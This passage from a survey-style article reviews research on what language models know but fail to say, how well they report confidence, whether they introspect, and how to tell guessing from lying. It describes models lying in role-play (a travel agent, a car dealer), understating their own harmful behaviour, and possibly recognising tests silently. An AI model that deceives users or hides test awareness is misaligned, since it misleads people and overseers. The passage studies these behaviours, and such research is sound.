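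In these cases the familiar name suppresses the warning, but a warning can also be present without stopping the model from answering. Ferrando and colleagues examined questions that an older chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered instead of declining, and found a feature that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

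This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing that a model contains a signal that it doesn't know the answer and answers anyway. But the feature predicts errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.73. If a developer used it to make the model decline most of the questions it would have got wrong, the model would also decline many it would have got right.

### Right answers that a model never writes

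The other kind of avoidable error requires evidence that the right answer is in the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They take a set of proposed answers, score each one, and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

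The scores can come from the model's output. One is the probability that the model would write the answer, and another is P(True), the probability that it replies "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. They can also come from a linear probe on the model's internal state after it has processed the question and the proposed answer. If the probe gives a higher average $K$ than any output-based score, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

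Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Proposed answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
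| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranks all eight correctly, although "BMW" is by far the most likely answer for the model to write.

One example doesn't prove much. A random ordering of these six answers would put the two right ones on top one time in 15, and so would a probe that simply favoured companies whose names appear in the question. The averages are more convincing. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Compared with the best of those scores,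 its average $K$ was 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B and 14% higher for Llama 3 8B, and the average over the three models was 40%. (A 40% increase would raise a $K$ of 0.5 to 0.7.)

Every comparison is between answers to the same question, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting which questions are easy. It may still rely on some other pattern, such as which names are plausible for a record label, but if so, much the same information was available to the output-based scores, which made poorer use of it.

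The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to these lists, and the probe ranked it first on 9% of all the questions (7.2% by a stricter count). An answer with a probability of 0.3% has only about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so most of these right answers were probably less likely than that. The probe may have succeeded by luck on some questions, especially those with few different wrong answers.

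The hidden knowledge was hard to use in practice. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. At least one sample was right on 44.3% of the questions, so the probe missed the right answer on nearly half of the questions where it could have chosen one. Even if the right answer had always been among the samples, the probe would have reached only 32.0%.

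### Facts that a model recalls only in context

Probes require access to a model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used only the models' responses. The title refers to two explanations for a wrong answer: the model never stored the fact, or it stored the fact but can't retrieve it.

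They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, sampling eight responses to each question. For one fact, that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the tests work like this:

- To test whether the model has encoded the fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the word "Boardwalk". It has to continue the text or answer a question about the missing name. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the responses to either task are right.
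- To test whether the model can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two ask where Oasis played first and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model has to get more than half of the responses right on all four.

The researchers measured encoding without a chain of thought, so that a model couldn't work out the answer by reasoning. They measured recall with and without one.

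GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning, the best models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures of recall became more common. Larger models therefore seem to store much more than they can readily retrieve.

The gap between encoded and recalled facts depends partly on how the terms are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two encoding tests, but it counts as recalled only if the model passes all four recall tests. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one encoding test for 99% of the facts and all four recall tests for only 66%, even though the tests are equally hard. Those numbers are close to the real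 results for the best models. Real results are not independent, because a model that passes one test of a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap. But they do make "95% encoded, 70% recalled" a poor measure of how much knowledge a model has but can't recall.

The encoding tests may also overestimate how many facts models have encoded, because about 100 words of an article can narrow down the answer considerably. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the passage, but they used another language model to identify them, and it may have missed some.

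Other comparisons in the study are stronger evidence that models can fail to recall facts they have encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the order of the article and 74% when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models. A model may therefore fail to produce "Oasis" but still pick it from a list, although a list also lets it rule out the wrong options.

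The most useful evidence comes from letting the models reason before they answer. Models designed to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without reasoning, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This comparison uses the same four questions with and without reasoning, so the unequal definitions don't affect it. GPT-5's recall rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them. The best models still couldn't recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

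It isn't obvious why reasoning helps with questions that need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues found that it made responses to the same question more consistently correct, which is evidence against the idea that it simply produces more varied guesses, one of which happens to be right. More likely, the model writes related facts about Oasis or Manchester clubs as it reasons, and these create a context more like the article it first learned the answer from. The extra passes through the network may help too.

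For many simple facts, the model could have avoided a wrong immediate answer by writing something else first. Nobody had to tell it the answer or look inside the network.

### When the right answer loses to a single token

Greedy decoding can also miss an answer that the model's probabilities favour, as in the earlier example of Lyon and Paris. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The right answer could start with the token "Saint" (probability 0.244), "C", as in "Cathedral" (0.131), or "St" (0.115), for a combined probability of 0.490. But the most probable single token is "Mos", the start of "Moscow" (0.312), so greedy decoding starts the wrong answer.

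Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the possible first tokens of the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. (This is a different use of "commitment" from the one in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study, which concerned when the odds stop changing.) They put 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine post-trained models under greedy decoding:

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Failures with the wrong first token, share of wrong answers |
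| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2,671 | 17% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,262 | 26% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,054 | 28% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The share of commitment failures rises from 16% to 47% with model size. Yeom and colleagues conclude from this that larger models more often fail on what they know, which is much too strong a conclusion.

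The main problem is that the measure uses the probability of the first token, which different answers can share. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model began with a token that could start the right answer but then gave a different one. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model was unlikely to continue with "Smith". These cases can't show that the right answer was available. The last column leaves them out and contains only 3% to 10% of the wrong answers.

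Some of the 80% may not be errors. The researchers marked a response wrong if it didn't match any listed name for the answer, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would count as a failure that starts with the right token.

The Saint Basil's example is also unusual for a large model. In the larger post-trained models, nearly all the right answer's probability is on one first token, and the model answers wrongly because a wrong token has more. In Qwen2.5 72B, the wrong token typically had 1.65 times the total probability of all the right ones. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings before choosing a token would therefore help little. In the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, it fixed about 2% of the wrong-first-token failures in the post-trained versions and about 6% in the base versions.

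In the remaining cases, the model's second choice was right, which can happen without a malfunction. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer 65% and another 35% on each of 100 questions, and one of the two is always right. Greedy decoding picks the first answer every time and gets 35 questions wrong. The right answer to each of those 35 had a probability of 0.35, so they all count as commitment failures if the two answers start with different tokens. Always choosing the second answer would have been worse, with 65 questions wrong.

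Post-training raises the probability that models assign to their wrong choices. When the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest post-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in the base models. This fits the evidence that post-training sharpens a model's probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model had a better answer available.

Yeom and colleagues also tested full-sentence answers, but their results conflict. In one analysis, the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the point where the model gave a wrong one, but in another it had almost none.

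### Putting the right first token back

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, avoid the word "know" and ask two narrower questions about the right answer's first token. They ask whether someone can read it from the network's middle layers, and whether the final layer gives it the highest score, so that the model will write it. A token could be readable in the middle layers and still not get the highest score in the final one.

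Eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each answered 500 factual questions. The right token counted as readable if it scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other birthplaces. One method of reading it applied the model's own final scoring step to the middle layers, and two others used small trained networks. Depending on the model and method, the right token was readable in 23% to 43% of the cases where the model didn't choose it. A control probe with randomised labels found it in 10% to 15%, so part of the apparent signal comes from the method. All three methods agreed in only 10% to 16% of the cases.

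Next they edited the final state to find what change would make the model choose the right token. A token's score is the dot product of the state and that token's vector. Suppose the right token's vector is (1, 0), the wrong token's is (0.6, 0.8), and the state is (1, 3). The right token scores 1, and the wrong one scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.

The edit raises the state's component along the right token's vector to its typical level when the model answers correctly. If that level is 8, the state becomes (8, 3), and the right token scores higher than the wrong one, 8 to 7.2. The wrong token's score rises too, because the two vectors point partly in the same direction. If the typical level were only 5, the scores would be 5 and 5.4, and the edit would fail. In the eight models, the original wrong token still scored higher for this reason in 7% to 16% of cases.

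When the researchers applied the edit as the models wrote their answers, it restored the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of the failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Moving the state by the same distance in a random direction almost never helped.

The first result is weak evidence about what the model knew, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, and the edit pushed directly towards its first token. Ruscio and Thompson's own comparison supports this reading. If the edit released an answer that was almost ready, it should have worked best where the right token was already readable in the middle layers. When they matched cases by how far behind the right token was, the edit worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often in the readable ones, although some of these differences could be chance.

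The full answers are a fairer test, because the model had to supply the rest of the answer itself, and it usually couldn't. Not all the successes indicate hidden knowledge, since a one-token answer is complete as soon as the edit works. For longer answers, the first token is a strong hint. After "Adam", a model might well continue with "Smith" on a question about economics, even if it hadn't connected the question to Adam Smith before.

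The edit was also less effective in some other models. In the Qwen3 family, it restored the first token in 47% of failures by the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85% of failures by the 14-billion-parameter model.

A different experiment in the same paper is better evidence that some errors are avoidable. Ruscio and Thompson kept the question the same but varied the instructions and layout around it. For each model, they found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts in which one version led to the right answer and the other to a wrong first token. They copied the state from the successful run into the failing one about three-quarters of the way through the network. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of the failing runs. Copying the state from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%.

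The copied state therefore carried information specific to the fact, and the network had produced it from the same question laid out differently. The samples are small, and the result again concerns only the first token of the failing run. But the successful runs had produced complete right answers without any edit, so the models could retrieve those facts.

### What counts as knowing

The tests of "knowing" differ mainly in how much help they give the model. In the Volvo example, the researchers had to propose "Volvo Buses" before the probe could rank it first. Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests supply a passage from the original article. Ruscio and Thompson's edit nearly supplies the first token. People also recognise names they can't recall, and sometimes recall them after hearing the first syllable. We would usually say they half know the answer, which describes many of these cases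 better than a plain yes or no.

An error can reasonably be called avoidable if the same model gives the right answer after a change that anyone could make without knowing the answer. Reasoning first meets this standard, and so does changing the prompt's layout, although a user wouldn't know in advance which layout works. Declining to answer meets it only if the warning signal is reliable enough to tell errors from correct answers. Adding the right answer to a list and steering the network towards the right token don't meet it, because both require knowing the answer.

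## What models can report about their own answers

Probes need access to a model's internal states, and counting answers takes many runs. Asking the model would be much easier. It could state how confident it is, list the answers it might give, or predict what it is about to write.

Even a perfect report can only give the odds of each answer, because the random draw hasn't happened yet. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names an animal, writing "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. The best prediction of the animal, "cat", is right 60% of the time, and the best prediction of its second letter, "a", is right 70% of the time because "cat" and "bat" share it.

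A model can't read the temperature setting from its own state either. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a report by Comsa and Shanahan that a model correctly identified its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether this requires inside information by showing other models the same prompts and sentences. The model that had written a sentence was no better than the others at judging the temperature setting used. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, so it was apparently judging the style of the text.

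### Confidence before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for a percentage twice. Before answering, a model had to estimate its chance of solving a problem without attempting it. It then answered the problem under greedy decoding, and finally estimated the chance that its answer was right. These are the results for the two commercial models:

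| Model and questions | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
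| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Confidence stated after the answer usually had a higher AUROC than confidence stated before it. The main exception was Claude on logic, where the AUROC fell. In the five open models, the AUROC rose in all 15 comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.08.

The most striking result is that Claude's confidence before answering mathematics problems predicted no better than chance which ones it would get right, probably because its state didn't yet contain the result of the working. Its confidence was more informative after answering, when it could process any slips or signs of confusion in the written working. But a different model could read the same working, so the improvement may not depend on information available only to Claude. Kale's comparison can't show whether it does.

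When a model samples its answers, the confidence it states afterwards can also depend on which answer was sampled. This can't explain Kale's results, because Kale used greedy decoding.

The calibration errors in the table are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use, because Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple sums right and always states 95% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but in a set where only 65% of its answers are right, it will look overconfident by 30 points. The AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers.

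For the open models, Kale also trained linear probes on the state at the end of each confidence prompt. Before the answer, the probes' AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 0.11 on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. After the answer, the differences were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that probes mostly outperformed stated confidence. The states therefore seem to contain information that is missing from the stated percentages, although a probe may partly have learned which questions are hard.

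The probes were also much better calibrated outside mathematics, but the comparison is unfair because each probe could learn the overall success rate from about a thousand labeled examples, while the models were given none.

Kale then tested how much of the later information was available earlier. A probe on the state after the answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. A second predictor learns to reproduce this estimate from the state before the answer:

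| Questions | Ordinary probe before the answer | Predictor trained on later estimates | Probe after the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The second predictor has the same input as the ordinary early probe, so its higher AUROC can't come from extra information about the question. It probably does better because it learns from a better target. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is labelled either "right" or "wrong", while the later probe might give it 0.6. Part of the gap between "before" and "after" therefore comes from the difficulty of training an early probe. The predictors transferred to new datasets of the same kind, but not reliably from one kind of question to another.

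Stated confidence can also differ from answer frequencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an error of only 0.07 or 0.08 on factual questions, while the answer frequencies of the larger Opus 4.6 had errors of 0.35 on SimpleQA and 0.39 on PopQA. The models and questions differ, so this only hints that a model can repeat an answer too consistently and still state a sensible percentage.

The confidence a model reports can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models separately how likely an answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. When a prompt requested a false answer, the first rating fell more than the second. A question that asks only for "confidence" could produce a mixture of the two.

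### Listing the possible answers

A percentage describes only one answer. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model can describe its whole answer distribution, as in "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille".

A perfect summary of this kind would help predict the model's next response as well as a large set of its responses would. To score a summary, they therefore sampled a new response, hid one word, and had a second model predict the word twice, once with the summary and once with 50 sampled responses. The score is the average distance between the two sets of predictions, so lower is better. In a check, 94% of the time this method gave a better score to a complete summary than to one that left out some possibilities.

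The scores below (multiplied by 1,000) are averages over three sets of factual questions. "One answer" means that the model's greedy answer served as the summary:

| Model | One answer | Asked for all possible answers | Reasoned about them first | Summarised ten of its own samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
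| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

For the larger models, asking for all the possible answers gave a worse description than a single answer did. One reason is that a single answer is often the right description, as with Gemma 3 27B, which gave the same answer every time on 71% of the questions. Another is that models listed alternatives they would rarely or never give. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned first, it offered several answers on 36% of the questions even though its samples all agreed. Models trained to reason did no better.

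Summarising samples worked because the samples put the distribution of answers into the text, much as a model can keep to a secret word once it has written the word down. Summarising them doesn't require self-knowledge. People who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, and the model itself scored 88 on the same questions.

The network may still contain the information despite this failure. With a little training, Nakkiran and colleagues' add-on learned to forecast a model's answer distribution from the question. An ordinary prompt may lead the model to list answers that seem plausible in general.

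### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

*In-Context Neurofeedback* illustrates privileged access with hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour. A language model would have privileged access to its upcoming answers if it could predict them better than an outsider could with the same evidence about its behaviour.

In the best-known test of this, Binder and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second letter of its response to a certain prompt would be. They then trained a second model on a record of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.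 Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

They suggest that a model does this by simulating itself. In a single pass through the layers, it works out the response it would give and then takes the second letter. If so, the model only has to perform its own computation, not observe it, while another network can only imitate that computation.

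This would also explain where the method failed. The trained models couldn't predict the length of a long response, the name of a story's main character or the sentiment of a film review, and a single pass can't write a whole story. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

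Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. A model resembles itself more than any other model does, so its answers may fit its own behaviour best even without introspection. A stricter test would compare the model with a nearly identical one, such as a model with the same design and training data but a different random starting point.

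In one of their experiments, they gave 21 open models the start of a text, $C$, and two possible next words. They measured each model's preference directly from its probabilities:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \ln P(w_1 \mid C) - \ln P(w_2 \mid C)$$

Song and colleagues compared two possible next words by taking the difference between the log probabilities a model gave them. If the probabilities are 3% and 1%, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. They also asked the model which word was the better continuation and calculated the same kind of difference from its reply. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After accounting for similarity, they found that a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

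This is strong evidence that models lack access to their own word probabilities without training, but it doesn't refute the earlier study, which trained its models to predict themselves. The wording of the questions may also have affected the results, because asking which word is "better" could lead a model to judge which is better English rather than say which it would write.

More recent models don't seem to do better without training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller models on nine sets of behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Each model predicted how often it would do this in different situations. The figures here are average correlations with the measured rates:

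| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

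Giving the model the exact questions improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. Averaging other models' predictions removes noise, so their higher figure is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears. In a fairer comparison, a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Asking the model about itself did clearly lower its estimates of harmful behaviour, which were 15 percentage points below its estimates for AI agents in general.

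These tests concern habits across many situations, which a single pass can't easily simulate, so the results don't rule out that a model can predict its own next word.

Studies of correctness come closer to the original question. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did when the models could see the answers, but the two did about equally well when they could see only the questions.

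Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that models tend to fail on the same questions, which could hide a signal in a model's states that is specific to its own correctness. They trained probes on one model's states to predict which questions a second model would get right. Over all the questions, these probes usually did as well as probes trained on the second model's own states. On questions that only one of the two models got right, probes trained on the second model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

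The 5% is an unreliable measure of how much private information there is. On those questions, the other model's success means the first model's failure, so any sign in the other model's state that it will succeed pushes the outside probe toward the wrong prediction. But this handicap exists only if the states contain signs of each model's own success, so the result is still evidence that models have some private information about facts.

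### Reports of planted concepts

In most of these tests, a model could base its report on the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) avoids this by changing the model's internal state directly. Lindsey adds a vector for a known concept, such as oceans, to that state and then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. The conversation doesn't mention the concept, so a correct report has to depend on the altered state.

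According to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials when its vector was at the most effective layer and strength. They failed to do so in the other 80%, even though the vector was present in every trial.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was best when a post-trained model was in its usual assistant role, which suggests that the ability comes largely from post-training.

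A false-alarm rate of zero shows that the models don't claim to notice an injected thought when nobody has injected one. But the injected vector might still disturb the network in a way that makes "yes" more likely, whatever the question. Naming the concept is better evidence, but a vector for oceans also makes the word "ocean" more likely in ordinary text. The evidence is most convincing when a model reports an unusual thought before it has written anything about the concept, and doesn't answer yes to unrelated questions under the same injection.

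These experiments show that some internal states can influence a model's report without first appearing in the text, but not that a model uses this ability when it states a percentage. Detecting a strong artificial signal is also different from reading the weaker, natural signs of a coming answer.

### What training adds

Developers can reward a model for stating calibrated confidence. One suitable rule subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of a right answer is $p$, the average penalty is

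$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

If a model is penalized by the squared difference between its stated confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), its average penalty is lowest when $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. Rewarding correctness alone gives the model no reason to state 70% rather than 100%.

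The rule rewards a good estimate whatever its source, so a model might learn to report a signal already in its internal state, or it might just learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) has the same ambiguity.

Two of Binder and colleagues' results suggest that the model already had a signal to draw on before training. Their training examples contained only the model's most likely response to each prompt, with no probabilities, so they couldn't have directly taught Llama how often it would give each response. Llama still learned to predict this on one task about animals. The average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, whereas after training on another model's responses it was 21.3.

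In the other experiment, they took a GPT-4o that could already predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without any further training in self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

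Training models to give more complicated reports looks more like teaching a new skill. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for odd behaviour and tested what caused it. In one case, a short program had parameters called "max" and "min", and Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the program in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

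They then trained models to predict whether an edit like this would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on a new source of prompts, and did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on each other's records, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training had apparently taught them how such models behave, without drawing on any private knowledge of themselves.

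Training can also change the behaviour a model is reporting on. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record improved some of its predictions but altered its behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

A model trained to report injected concepts can also report some that were not in its training examples. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to name injected concepts, and the model correctly reported "volcano", which had never been injected during training. It must have learned to use something in its internal state that is more general than a list of memorised cases. However, the researchers had injected the signal it was reporting.

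### Translating internal states into text

Researchers can also extract a model's internal state and have a network describe it in words, instead of training the model to report on itself in conversation. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, use the model itself to describe its states. They give it a false claim that the capital of France is New York, ask it for the capital, and record its states while it reasons. They then put each state in place of the x in the unfinished sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and let the model continue. If the continuation mentions Paris, they count that state towards Paris.

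The share of a model's internal states that produce each answer shows which answer dominates. This measure predicted the final answers of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and strengthening one answer in the states led the models to give it in 67% to 85% of cases. After seeing examples, the models could also often predict which answer dominated their own states. This may not require introspection, since an outsider might be able to make the same prediction from the prompt and the reasoning.

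Two newer tools use networks trained to interpret a model's internal states. An activation oracle answers questions about a state, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, reports that such interpreters usually work better when built from the model under study than from a different one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found the same for models trained to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached only 24% to 66% of its own. Llama's advantage may just mean that its layers can already process its own states, while Qwen has to learn an unfamiliar format.

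Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools help explain natural behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour of Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 had worked overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

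The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it affected. But the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Some of the tools' descriptions helped Opus, while others misled it.

The same kinds of tool have worked well on models that researchers had given a secret through training. Reading one such model's state just before its response, and looking for a concept that appeared nowhere in the conversation, was enough to find its hidden word. This shows that a translator can sometimes find a word the model hasn't written, though the secret was the same in every run, so the translator wasn't reading a choice specific to that run. The test on natural behaviour was harder because the tools had to find the reason for a response.

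Developers already use interpretability tools to investigate questions about models that they can't check any other way. Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use these tools to investigate questions such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Most examples in those reports come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. Researchers can check a translation of an upcoming answer much more easily, by letting the model finish and comparing the two.

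## Guessing, lying and honesty

If a probe finds "Canberra" in a model's internal state and the model then writes "Sydney", the answer could be a lie, or the random sampling of words could have produced it. A standard for judging whether a model is honest must account for answers that can vary from run to run.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that AI developers call a model "honest" in two senses: it gives accurate information, or it is accurate about its own internal state. Suppose a model, when asked for Australia's capital, names Canberra in 80% of runs and Sydney in 20%. It fails the first standard in one run out of five. Under the second, "Sydney, without a doubt" misdescribes the model's state, while "probably Canberra, possibly Sydney" describes it well in every run. A single response is only one draw, so it isn't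 enough to judge a model by either standard.

### Four ways to answer "Sydney"

Suppose four models have each told a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Repeating the same prompt many times might give these results:

| What happened | Canberra | Sydney | Other cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlucky draw | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Guess | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Consistent error | 1% | 98% | 1% |
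| Lie | 5% | 95% | 0% |

A language model can wrongly say that Sydney is Australia's capital for different reasons. It may give Canberra the highest probability but draw Sydney by chance. It may be guessing, with no answer clearly more probable than the others. It may have learned the error and repeat it consistently. It may also be lying, like a model playing a travel agent who has Sydney hotel rooms to sell to tourists who want to stay in the capital. When a tourist mentions having a map, that same model names Canberra in 99% of runs.

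The last two rows look almost the same, so repeating one prompt can't separate a lie from an error. Shanahan and colleagues suggest two tests. The first is to regenerate the answer several times. If the model is making things up, its answers will vary widely, whereas a false answer given "in good faith" will barely vary. The second test, for deception, is to ask the same question in different contexts, such as when a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to mislead each buyer about a different fact, so someone who plays both buyers can catch the dealer lying.

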